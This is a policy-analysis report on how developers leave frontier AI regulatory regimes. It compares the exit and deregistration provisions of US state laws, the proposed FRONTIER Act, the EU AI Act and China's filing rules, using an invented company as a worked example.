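# Designing exit, sunset and deregistration rules for frontier AI oversight

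## What it means to leave a frontier AI regime

A frontier AI regime is a body of law that places special duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Most of these duties concern disclosure: publishing a safety plan, reporting serious incidents and, in some places, paying for an outside audit. A developer comes under the regime by crossing a threshold, usually of computation and often of money as well. Exit occurs when a developer or a model falls outside the regime again. The developer may cause it, for example by deleting a model, or a legislature may, for example by raising the threshold. Deregistration, the formal removal of a developer from an official register, is one of several ways to exit.

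California passed the first of the US state laws, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025). New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois followed in July 2026 with an act that adds a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act covers similar subjects but has a lower threshold. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, was pending in a House committee in September 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). Regimes for chemicals, arms exports, finance, air pollution and online platforms have faced the same problem for longer.

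### Compute, weights and money

A developer trains a model by using a very large body of data to adjust a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs improve. The weights are the finished product. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model without repeating the training, and copying them leaves the original in place.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. All three state laws set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Reaching it would take roughly 10,000 A100s running for a year at their full rated speed, which real training runs do not reach.

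In the state laws, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training compute exceeds that threshold. A frontier developer is a person or organisation that has trained such a model or begun to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, and it has more obligations. The California Legislature counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's total compute. The total can therefore rise after the first training run but never fall, so a developer cannot bring a model back under a fixed compute threshold.

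Lawmakers chose compute mostly because it helps decide which models should enter a regime. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, outsiders such as cloud providers can check it, and cutting it to escape the law generally means building a weaker model. Heim and Koessler make this case but consider compute a crude proxy for risk, good for deciding which models deserve a closer look but poor for deciding what should then happen to them. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock and colleagues, 2024) describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions built on such layers of proxies tend to drift from their purpose. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025)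 cites o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the usual compute threshold.

Much of the case for using training compute to decide which models to regulate no longer applies at exit, because the model exists by then and evaluators can test what it does instead of guessing from the size of its training run. An exit rule can therefore demand better evidence than an entry rule. Heim and Koessler make a related argument that a law may impose precautions based on compute alone, provided it also allows their removal once they prove unnecessary.

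Thresholds based on training cost or revenue are meant to spare small organisations. Training compute gets cheaper over time, so a fixed compute threshold will eventually cover developers with modest budgets. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, addressed this by covering only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. The 2025 law uses revenue instead, and its findings mention not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

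### What triggers coverage, and when the trigger stops

Coverage can depend on an activity, a possession or a feature of the organisation. An activity trigger applies while a developer is preparing or conducting a large training run. A possession trigger applies while it holds a model, the weights or the machines. President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 had a possession trigger for computing clusters above a certain capacity. An organisation trigger depends on size, measured by revenue or spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour organisation triggers, partly because companies change more slowly than models do. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one.

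Northmere, an invented company, trains one large model and never trains another. The training run lasts from February to August 2027 and uses 2 × 10^26 operations. The company spends $1.2 billion on research that year and $200 million in 2028, and its research spending stays low after that. It starts selling access to the model in October 2027. Revenue is $90 million in 2027, $620 million in 2028 and $310 million in 2029. Northmere withdraws the model from sale at the end of June 2029, but its own engineers go on using it until May 2031, when the company deletes the last copy it knows of.

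| If coverage depends on | Northmere leaves in | At that moment it is |
|---|---|---|
| conducting a large training run | August 2027 | holding a finished model it has yet to release |
| research spending above $1 billion, last year or planned this year | January 2029 | selling the model |
| revenue above $500 million last year | January 2030 | using the model in-house |
| holding the weights | May 2031 | doing nothing with the model |

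The dates lie almost four years apart, for one company with one model. The activity trigger lets Northmere go before the public has even met the product. The revenue test works with a year's delay, so Northmere does not count as large in 2028, when its sales peak, and does count as large for the whole of 2029, though it sells nothing in the second half. (Under the state laws revenue settles only which tier of duties applies; a frontier developer of any size has some.)

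Most drafters combine tests, and how they join them determines how a developer can leave. A developer gets out by failing either test if coverage requires both, but has to fail both if either is enough for coverage. Bullock and colleagues trace this through the drafts of SB 1047. The May 2024 version covered models above 10^26 operations *or* of comparable capability, which guarded against missing dangerous models. The final version covered models above 10^26 operations *and* above $100 million in cost, which guarded against catching cheap ones. The FRONTIER Act's tier for large developers also requires both revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in spending, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A definition that joins its tests with "and" covers fewer developers and is easier to leave, unless another clause keeps them covered.

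### What has ended when a developer stops

The laws are meant to address the risk Northmere poses, which has no verifiable end date, unlike its training, its sales and its possession of the weights. The California Legislature defines catastrophic risk as arising from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. New York uses the same four terms, and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the Illinois definition as virtually identical. Under that definition, Northmere can still pose catastrophic risk in 2030 because it stores and uses the model.

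It makes sense to include storage, because a thief who copies the weights gets the same model whether or not the company is still selling it, and a company that is winding down may well have fewer people watching its servers. In-house use carries dangers too. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer using a powerful model to make money on the financial markets, where the danger comes partly from the other systems around it. A stored model can also be improved. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, and the fine-tuning they describe typically takes around 1 per cent of the original compute. The 1 per cent figure dates from 2024, and developers now spend a larger share on this stage, but they can still make an old model markedly more capable without setting off an activity trigger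 for large training runs.

After Northmere deletes the model, its staff still know how they built it, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count the theft of such algorithmic secrets among the serious risks of frontier development. Copies may also remain with a former partner or on a forgotten backup.

The risk could also be gone well before May 2031. If by 2029 anyone can download a model that does everything Northmere's does, guarding Northmere's copy protects very little. Bullock and colleagues discuss a somewhat similar definition of "frontier", under which models leave the category once regulators understand them well enough. But a model that has been overtaken can still be dangerous. The California Legislature acknowledges in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and a weapon-making capability does not become safe because a rival's model also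 has it.

### Four endings that look alike

So far, exit has meant that something about the developer, Northmere, changed and the regime no longer covers it. Three other events are easy to mistake for this kind of exit.

A model can leave a frontier AI regime while its developer remains covered. A company with five frontier models that retires the oldest no longer has to report on that model, but it is still a frontier developer and still needs a company-wide safety plan. Northmere has only one model, so retiring it would end both the model's obligations and the company's. A drafter thinking of a company like Northmere may write a single exit clause when the rules need one for models and another for developers.

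A developer can leave a frontier AI regime because the threshold rises, even if its models stay the same. In the 1990s the US government controlled exports of supercomputers, defined by how many operations they could perform per second. Ordinary commercial machines soon reached that level, and the Clinton administration had to revise the threshold repeatedly, as Bullock and colleagues recount. Machines that fell below the new threshold were no longer controlled, though they had not changed. AI thresholds will likely come under similar pressure. Only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

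Finally, the rule itself can end. A sunset is a date on which a law, designation or order lapses unless someone acts to renew it. If no one does, every developer leaves the regime at the same time, whether or not it has been careful. Repeal has the same effect. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which ended its reporting duties.

When a developer leaves a regime because its own circumstances have changed, and someone has verified the change, the exit is some evidence that the danger has shrunk. An exit caused by a raised threshold or an expired law is no evidence about the company, which may still have the same weights on the same servers. If a regulator's register marks both kinds of exit as "no longer covered", outsiders can't tell them apart.

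### Letting go too early, holding on too long

An exit rule can fail by releasing a developer that still poses the risk or by holding one that no longer does. A wrongful release mostly endangers the public. The California and New York laws define the risk as that of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. Ordinary liability law would in principle make the developer pay for some of this, but a company that has stopped trading may have little to pay with. The regulator would also know less about the company, because a released developer no longer has to report critical safety incidents, which under both laws include a theft of model weights that results in death or bodily injury.

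Wrongful retention first burdens the developer. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the amended RAISE Act, a large frontier developer must review its safety framework every year, submit summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use (every three months, unless the regulator agrees to another schedule), renew a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the regulator's running costs. Illinois also requires an audit. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that retention also strains the regulator, because few officials have the technical skill to oversee AI developers and time spent on a dormant company is time away from the companies at the frontier. They do not quantify either error. A developer that can never leave the regime also gets no legal benefit from deleting its model weights, so it might as well keep them.

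Keeping a company in the regime too long is easier to notice than releasing it too early, because the company will complain and show what compliance costs it. A company released too early will say nothing, and nobody may notice the mistake until there is an incident. Without other checks, a regulator that responds to complaints will therefore tend to release companies too early.

As a rough test, a duty is worth keeping when p × L is greater than C, where C is what the duty costs in a year, L is the loss from an incident, and p is the amount by which the duty lowers the chance of that incident during the year. Suppose that L is $1 billion, the bottom of the statutory range for property damage, and that the full set of duties costs Northmere and the regulator $2 million a year. The duties are then worth keeping if they lower the annual chance of an incident by more than 0.2 percentage points,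 or one chance in 500. Nobody can say with confidence whether Northmere's duties would meet that threshold in 2030.

It helps, though, that p measures what the duty achieves rather than how dangerous the company is. A requirement to keep stored weights secure might substantially lower the chance of theft at small expense, but a yearly audit of a training programme that no longer exists does not lower the chance of harm, however large L may be. Because the result can differ for each duty, a rule that must either release Northmere from all its duties or keep them all in force will get some of them wrong.

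## What current AI laws and bills say about leaving

Legislators have so far written very few rules for how AI developers can leave oversight, whether for a single duty or for all of them together. The US state laws define which developers are covered, and readers have to infer from those definitions how a developer stops being covered. The FRONTIER Act would create a national register with no procedure for coming off it. The EU AI Act has an exit procedure for only some of the models it covers. China has the plainest rule, which requires a company that closes a service to cancel its filing.

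### A status with no end date

California defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model, according to the California Department of Technology, which must review the state's definitions every year. The New York State Senate used the same wording in the March 2026 amendment to the RAISE Act, and Illinois uses the same test. A company that has trained a model will always have trained it, so on an ordinary reading the status is permanent. If Northmere deletes its last known copy in May 2031, it will still fit the definition in 2040, even if it has moved into an unrelated business by then.

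The definition also requires that the developer has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations of compute, and a company can stop meeting this requirement. Suppose it starts a run of 2 × 10^26 operations and gives up at 3 × 10^25. It was a frontier developer while it intended to finish, but it stops being one when it gives up, and nobody has to approve or record the change. Northmere cannot leave this way because it finished its run.

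Lawyers have described frontier developer status inconsistently. Acheson and Epstein (2025), in *California SB 53*, a compliance guide from the law firm Nelson Mullins, advise that a company that qualifies as a frontier developer for a model keeps its obligations for that model, even if its compute use later drops below the threshold. This interpretation fits the words "has trained", but they cite no statutory text for it, as they do for most of their other points, and they do not discuss what happens if the company deletes the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives the New York definition correctly, but its checklist tells companies to ask whether their "current training" exceeds the threshold. Under that test, Northmere would be free of its obligations in September 2027, a month before it sells anything.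 The checklist may only be loose shorthand, but a company that relied on it would wrongly conclude that it had left.

California's Legislature seems not to have wanted the status to be permanent. It requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes that would make the term cover developers "who are themselves at the frontier" of AI development. A company whose only model dates from 2027 will not be at the frontier in 2040. But the department can only recommend changes, so the definition stays as it is until the Legislature amends it. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

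Permanent lower-tier status puts very little burden on a dormant company. In New York, a frontier developer below the large tier must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. None of these duties recurs on a fixed date, so a dormant company has no regular filings to make. If a thief took Northmere's weights in 2030 and someone died as a result, Northmere would have to report it, which seems right. A company would still want to know whether its status is permanent.

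A company that buys the weights does not become a frontier developer if it has never carried out a training run of that size, because the definition depends on who trained the model. Davis Wright Tremaine takes the same view of companies that only use or host models developed by others. If Northmere sold its only copy to such a buyer in 2029, Northmere would still be a frontier developer even though it no longer had a model, and the buyer would not be one. New York's penalty for operating without a disclosure statement does refer to "any person" who operates "a large frontier model". But the act does not define that term, and the underlying duty falls only on large frontier developers, so the penalty would be a weak basis for pursuing the buyer.

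### What falling revenue changes

The large tier works differently because its revenue test looks only at "the preceding calendar year", so a company's status can change every 1 January. Northmere drops out in January 2030 without applying to anyone, and nobody checks. It may not know that day that it has left, because companies usually finish their accounts weeks or months after the year ends.

California has no register of developers, so a company leaving the large tier has no registration to cancel. It stops sending the state's Office of Emergency Services its summaries of risks from internal use. If the company is private and does not publish its revenue, the office cannot easily tell whether the company has left the tier or is breaking the law.

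A company that leaves the large tier also escapes most of the enforcement. The New York attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only when "a large frontier developer" fails to file a document, report an incident or follow its own safety framework. Acheson and Epstein describe California's penalty in the same terms. In 2030 Northmere is still running its model on its own servers and must still report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the RAISE Act sets no fine for failing to. The attorney general may have other powers to act against a company that breaks the law, but a drafter should not count on them.

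The same test can also keep a company under the law when it ought to be able to leave. The test counts revenue from any source, including that of affiliates. A supermarket group with sales of $40 billion that trained one frontier model and then deleted every copy would still count as having trained one, so it would remain a large frontier developer for as long as its revenue stayed above $500 million. Read literally, the law would still require it to publish a safety framework for its frontier models and review the framework every year, even though it no longer had any frontier models.

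New York's act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. This clause might release the supermarket, since a group with no model could argue that nothing remains for the act to apply to. It might also release a company that has kept its model. If Northmere trained its model in Texas, stopped selling it in New York in June 2029 and then ran it only on servers outside New York, it could claim that the act no longer applied. Storage appears in the act's definition of catastrophic risk but not in this clause, so weights stored unused on a New York server might also fall outside the act.

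### New York's register

Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York State unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the reported information changes materially. After notice and a hearing, the regulator can fine a developer $1,000 for each day without a statement and collect any unpaid share of costs.

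The regulator is DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services. It opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and large developers must register by 1 January 2027.

The statute has no provision for withdrawing a statement. Suppose Northmere operates in New York throughout and files at the start of 2029. Its statement remains current until the end of 2030, a year after Northmere has ceased to be large, and Northmere can then let it lapse. Northmere does not have to tell the office that its status has changed, or affirm that it has stopped training, as a 2024 proposal from the US Commerce Department would have required. The rule on material changes does not cover a change in revenue, because the statute does not list revenue among the items in the statement, though the office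 may ask for more.

However, Northmere's name may stay on the public list. The office must publish a list of large frontier developers "who have filed disclosure statements". Northmere has filed one, and the statute doesn't require the office to remove the company's name later. An investor or journalist reading the list in 2035 could reasonably think that the state still supervises the company.

The gap also complicates funding. The statute requires the department to divide the office's running costs among large frontier developers in "pro rata shares" but doesn't say how to calculate them. If the office costs $6 million a year and six developers pay equally, each pays $1 million. If one leaves, the other five pay $1.2 million each, so they have a reason to object to its departure. If the department does not learn that Northmere has left, it may bill Northmere for 2030. The statute also has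 no rule for a developer that stops operating partway through a year. The supermarket group would not need a disclosure statement, because it no longer develops, deploys or operates a frontier model, but the sentence on costs has no such condition and could still apply to it.

The office could fix much of this itself. The act authorises it to adopt rules "as needed" and to decide the form of the disclosure statement. It could add a withdrawal form to the portal, record the date on which each developer left the large tier and set a rule for billing developers for part of a year. EconoTimes describes the portal only as a place to register, but a news report on its launch probably wouldn't mention withdrawal anyway. A withdrawal form could take Northmere off the list, but Northmere would still be a frontier developer because the statute defines that status.

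The question will matter more if New York adds to the duties, because a company that remained in the large tier by accident would then face much higher compliance costs. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports on a proposed second version of the act that would require independent audits and could limit the computing resources AI companies use.

### The FRONTIER Act

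Representative Obernolte introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. Its lowest tier uses the same "has trained" wording as the state laws, and it has two tiers above that:

| Tier | Revenue over the preceding 36 months | AI spending over the same period |
|---|---|---|
| Large | above $50 million | at least $1 billion |
| Very large | above $5 billion | at least $10 billion |

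Falling below either figure is enough to leave a tier, and the test applies afresh on the first day of each month.

A large developer must file a disclosure statement within 90 days of when it "first qualifies" or within a year of enactment, whichever is later. It must renew the statement every year and pay a fee. The penalty for operating without a current statement is $10,000 a day, compared with $1,000 in New York. A company that wrongly believed for a year that the rules no longer covered it would owe up to $3.65 million.

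None of the bill's nine sections covers deregistration, withdrawal or inactivity. As in New York, a developer that stops can let its statement lapse, and the public list covers every large frontier developer that has filed. The 90-day period runs from when a developer first qualifies as large. A developer that first qualified years ago, drops out of the large tier in March and qualifies again in November may therefore get no second period, and could be in breach on the day it returns.

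The bill also has no rule for obligations that are still outstanding when a developer changes tier. A very large developer must hire a licensed private assessor, which reports on the developer's safety measures at least every six months. The developer then has 30 days to send the government its own report on the findings. If a damning assessment arrives on 20 June and the developer stops being very large on 1 July, no clause settles whether it still owes the report due on 20 July. A regulation that raises a threshold would affect only obligations arising after it takes effect, so earlier ones would survive, but the bill has no equivalent rule for a developer that shrinks.

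The bill also has a careful exit rule in a different part. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, by an order that lapses unless renewed. Each order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets them or the danger passes. The developer can apply at any time to have the order lifted, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days with written reasons. A deregistration clause could borrow most of this, though 14 days might be too short to check that a company has really stopped.

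The bill could also remove many developers from the state regimes at once. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The word "new" leaves room to argue that laws already in force would survive. If they did not, developers' state duties would end on the day of enactment, because the bill sets no later start date for that section. The federal duties to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register would begin a year later. Some companies covered by the state laws would never have those federal duties. For example, a developer with revenue of $600 million a year that had spent $700 million on AI over three years is large under the state laws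 but would not be under the bill.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns its heaviest duties by model instead of by company. They cover general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and fall on the provider, broadly the company that develops the model and puts it on the market. Under Article 51, a model enters this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US threshold.

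Article 52 gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the test, or after the provider learns that it will. With that notification, the provider may argue that its model is an exception that poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the arguments do not persuade the Commission, the model stays in the class.

This is more a chance to avoid entry than a way out, and it comes very early. Northmere's run is twenty times the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. At a steady rate of compute from February to August 2027, the run would pass that threshold about a week and a half after starting. Northmere would have known this beforehand, and in its 2025 guidelines the Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before a large run begins. If Northmere planned to sell in Europe, it would therefore have to argue that its model was harmless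 before the model existed in any useful form.

The Commission can also designate a model itself, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. Article 52 provides a way to remove the designation later only for these models. Six months after the designation, the provider can ask for a reassessment, giving "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since. The Commission can choose whether to reassess the model. If it does and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

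The Commission has no deadline for its answer, so a provider can wait more than six months between requests. If the Commission designates a model on 1 March 2027, the provider can first ask for a reassessment on 1 September. If the Commission then takes three months to reassess the model and refuses, the provider can ask again on 1 June 2028. The wording also leaves a small loophole, because the second wait runs only from a decision that follows a reassessment. A provider whose request the Commission declines to consider could apparently ask again the next day.

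The larger gap concerns models like Northmere's, which enter the class through the compute presumption. Only providers of models that the Commission has designated can ask for reassessment, and cumulative compute never falls. By 2031 Northmere would have a good argument for leaving the class, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and a model from 2027 will probably be far behind them. But Article 52 provides for such arguments only with the original notification, when the model compared best with others. A provider could still write to the Commission, which might well listen because it must keep its published list of these models up to date, but the provider would be relying on goodwill rather than the written procedure available for designated models.

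Articles 51 and 52 of the EU AI Act don't cover models that providers take off the market. The Commission's guidelines treat later development by the same provider as part of the original model's life, so a provider cannot leave oversight by updating a model and calling it new. The Commission's November 2025 proposal, which led to the 2026 amendments to the Act, left both articles unchanged.

### China's duty to cancel

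Under China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, a company whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, within ten working days of starting the service. When it ends the service, it must cancel the filing within twenty working days and make suitable arrangements for the closure. If it fails to cancel the filing, the regulator can do so. The 2023 rules on generative AI apply the same filing, updating and cancellation requirements to public chatbots and similar services that can influence opinion.

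This keeps the list from going stale, because a departing company must cancel by a known date and the regulator can remove one that has collapsed or stopped responding. But the filing covers a service, not the model behind it, and the filing rules do not require the company to report what has happened to the weights. The generative AI rules do not cover a company that uses a model only internally, so Northmere, if it were Chinese, would cancel its filing in July 2029 and keep running its model for almost two more years.

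### The exit routes compared

The table treats the two routes into the EU's class separately, because they lead to different exits.

| Regime | What triggers coverage | Way out | Who acts | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois, lower tier | having trained a frontier model, or begun to | none after a completed run; abandoning a run before it reaches 10^26 operations | nobody | whether deleting or selling the model changes anything |
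| The same three states, large tier | the above, plus revenue over $500 million last year | revenue falls | nobody; the change is automatic on 1 January | who checks the fall |
| New York's register | being large and developing, deploying or operating a model in the state | the disclosure statement lapses | the developer, by not renewing | removal from the public list; bills for part of a year |
| FRONTIER Act, upper tiers | revenue and AI spending over 36 months | either figure falls below its threshold | nobody; the test applies monthly | deregistration; unfinished reports; time to file on return |
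| EU AI Act, by presumption | training compute above 10^25 operations | arguments sent with the first notification | the provider argues and the Commission decides | any later reassessment |
| EU AI Act, by designation | a Commission decision | a reasoned request after six months | the provider asks and the Commission may reassess | a deadline for the answer |
| China's algorithm filing | a public service that can shape opinion | cancellation within 20 working days of closure | the provider, or the regulator if the provider fails to | what happens to the model afterwards |

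## Choosing the lookback period and the exit threshold

Under the state laws, a developer leaves the large tier after one calendar year of low revenue, and the figure that lets it out is the same $500 million that brought it in. A drafter could change both the length of time and the figure. The lookback period is the stretch of past time that decides whether a regime still covers someone, and the exit threshold is the level below which they may leave. Together they give a general rule, under which a developer leaves at time t if

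m(s) < X for every moment s from t − T to t

where m is whatever the regime measures (compute, spending or revenue), X is the exit threshold and T is the lookback period. In words, a developer leaves once its measure has stayed below the exit threshold for the whole lookback period. If the measure touches X again, even briefly, the count starts afresh, so the exit date always falls T after the last moment at which m was at or above X. Coverage begins at the entry threshold, E. When X is lower than E, the gap between them is the buffer.

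### Peak, sum or average

The formula works only once the drafter has defined m. If a developer uses 3 × 10^26 operations in one month and none in the next 35, its peak is three times the threshold in the state laws. Its average over the 36 months is only about 8 × 10^24 operations a month, and judging by that average would make it look like a minor developer.

A peak test suits training runs because the laws target single powerful models. Summing compute across runs could wrongly cover a developer with no frontier model, since ten models trained with 2 × 10^25 operations each add up to twice the threshold.

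A sum over a long window suits spending, which is uneven. A developer might pay for a year's chips in a single month, and the total is the same whichever month that is. An average is the sum divided by the length of the window, so the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion over 36 months is the same test as an average of $333 million a year. The yearly figure is safer to write into a law, because if a later amendment cut the window to 12 months and left the $1 billion unchanged, a developer would stay covered only if it spent three times as fast.

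The definition of the measure should also leave companies little room to choose their own total. The U.S. House of Representatives' bill counts AI spending regardless of how a company's accounts treat it, so a developer cannot lower its total by spreading a cost over several years. Similarly, the Securities and Exchange Commission's *Rules Implementing Amendments to the Investment Advisers Act of 1940* (2011) ended an option that had let some investment advisers pick their regulator by including or leaving out certain assets.

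The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a sum and a peak by totalling a plant's quantity of a chemical for each year and using the highest of the previous three years. This test applies to Schedule 2 chemicals, which can serve as weapons or as ingredients for them but also have some commercial uses. Under Part VII of the treaty, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, governments must declare any site with a plant that produced, processed or consumed more than a set amount in "any of the previous three calendar years". The amount is 1 kilogram, 100 kilograms or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical. A plant that made 1.5 tonnes of a chemical with a 1-tonne limit, and then nothing for two years, therefore remains covered, although a test based on its three-year average of half a tonne would have released it.

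The treaty also covers a plant that expects to pass the limit in the coming year, so a plant can leave only when it has neither recent activity nor plans. An AI exit rule could easily borrow this condition. It would then keep covering a developer that has trained nothing for two years but has booked computers for a large run next spring.

### Calendar years and rolling windows

A calendar-year test fits the way companies keep accounts, but how long an activity counts depends on the month in which it happened. If the test looks at the preceding calendar year, something a developer did in January 2027 counts until the end of 2028, almost two years later, while something it did in December 2027 counts for little more than one year. The chemical treaty's three-year lookback works the same way. A plant that last passed the limit in March 2024 leaves at the start of 2028, after three years and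 nine months, and one that last passed it in December 2024 leaves on the same date.

Calendar years can also split one burst of activity in two. A developer that earns $900 million evenly between July and the following June, and nothing before or after, has revenue of $450 million in each calendar year and never passes the $500 million test. A law that counted compute by year would have the same problem, since a training run that spans New Year might fall below the threshold in both years. The state laws avoid this for entry because they count a model's total compute, whenever the developer used it. An exit rule should treat a run as one event and start the lookback period on the run's last day.

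A rolling window, such as the 36 months in the FRONTIER Act's monthly test, has the same length whenever the activity took place. Suppose a developer spends $50 million a month on AI for 24 months, or $1.2 billion in all, and then nothing, while its revenue stays above the bill's $50 million floor. The large tier includes anyone who spent "not less than" $1 billion in the window. Twenty months of spending total exactly $1 billion, which keeps the developer in the tier, while 19 months total $950 million. The developer therefore leaves the tier when only 19 months of its spending remain in the window.

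| Test on the first day of | Months of spending in the window | Total | Large? |
|---|---|---|---|
| month 21 | 20 (months 1 to 20) | $1 billion | yes, for the first time |
| month 25 | 24 (months 1 to 24) | $1.2 billion | yes; spending has just stopped |
| month 37 | 24 (months 1 to 24) | $1.2 billion | yes |
| month 38 | 23 (months 2 to 24) | $1.15 billion | yes |
| month 41 | 20 (months 5 to 24) | $1 billion | yes |
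| month 42 | 19 (months 6 to 24) | $950 million | no |

Spending stops at the start of month 25, and the developer leaves 17 months later, at the start of month 42. The total stays the same for the first 12 months because the window still reaches back to month 1. It then falls by $50 million a month and drops below $1 billion after five more months. If the drafters had written "more than" instead of "not less than", the developer would have left a month earlier.

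A developer that spends at a steady rate leaves 36 − n months after it stops spending, where n is the largest number of months' spending that totals less than $1 billion. At $100 million a month, n is 9 and the developer leaves after 27 months. At $30 million a month, n is 33 and a developer that had spent long enough to qualify would leave after three months. A sum test holds heavy spenders for longer, which seems reasonable, since they are likely to have built more. The test is also slow to bring developers in. The developer in the table counts as large for four of the 24 months in which it is spending and for the 17 months after it stops.

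The bill counts security and evaluation as AI spending, so a developer that keeps guarding its stored weights can stay in the large tier longer than one that stops. If the developer keeps paying $3 million a month to guard its weights, its total at the start of month 42 is $1.001 billion, and it stays in the large tier for another month. The sum is small, but a drafter could remove the problem by excluding security costs from the exit test.

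### How long to look back

A lookback period for training runs has to be longer than the normal gap between them. Suppose a developer carries out large training runs in months 0, 14 and 30, and each takes no time. With a 12-month lookback, it leaves the regime in month 12, comes back in month 14, leaves in month 26 and comes back in month 30. It has spent six of the 30 months outside the regime without stopping frontier development. If the law also allowed 90 days to comply after each return, the total time in which it didn't have to comply would rise to twelve months.

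With a 24-month lookback, the developer never leaves oversight between runs, because the gaps are only 14 and 16 months. Any period longer than 16 months would also work. But a longer lookback delays exit after the final run. If the run in month 30 is the last, the developer leaves in month 54 instead of month 42, when it would leave under a 12-month lookback.

The relevant gap is from the end of one run to the start of the next, because real runs take months and the developer is plainly active throughout. If four-month runs begin in months 0, 14 and 30, the gaps are 10 and 12 months, not 14 and 16.

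Much of the work on a new model takes place in that interval. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6 per cent of spending on computing for research and development at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. (These are shares of spending, so the shares of actual operations may differ.) In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas explains that developers need experiments to check their methods before they commit to a long and costly run. A developer between runs may therefore be as busy as ever, and it still holds the weights of its last model.

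The main argument for a long lookback is that developers run experiments between large training runs, so a short period may contain no large run. A short period also makes it easier for a developer to time its runs around the rule. A regime could get much of the benefit of a long lookback with a shorter one by measuring spending instead of runs, because spending continues through the experiments.

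The argument for a short lookback period is that a longer one mostly burdens companies that really have stopped training. If a full set of duties costs a developer and its regulator $2 million a year, as in the earlier example, a 36-month lookback costs $2 million more than a 24-month one for every company that never trains again. An idle developer also falls behind the frontier faster than it used to. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for how badly its models predict a fixed set of code after pretraining. The error has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. A company that trained its last model two years ago is now unlikely to be near the frontier, although its old model may still be harmful.

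The EU chose a short lookback period for online platforms. Its Digital Services Act places extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Under Article 33, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the Commission must remove a service from this group if its user count stays below the threshold for "an uninterrupted period of one year".

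The European Commission has used this rule to release Stripchat, a pornography site. It designated the site on 20 December 2023 and released it on 27 May 2025, according to its list of large platforms. Stripchat had asked to leave, and officials checked that its user numbers had been low for the full year, according to the Commission's *Commission opens investigations to safeguard minors from pornographic content under the DSA*. The extra duties ended four months after the decision. A platform in Stripchat's position must therefore wait at least 16 months after its user numbers fall, plus the time the Commission takes to decide. The decision moved Stripchat down a tier, since the ordinary duties of the Digital Services Act still apply to it, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against pornographic platforms* notes.

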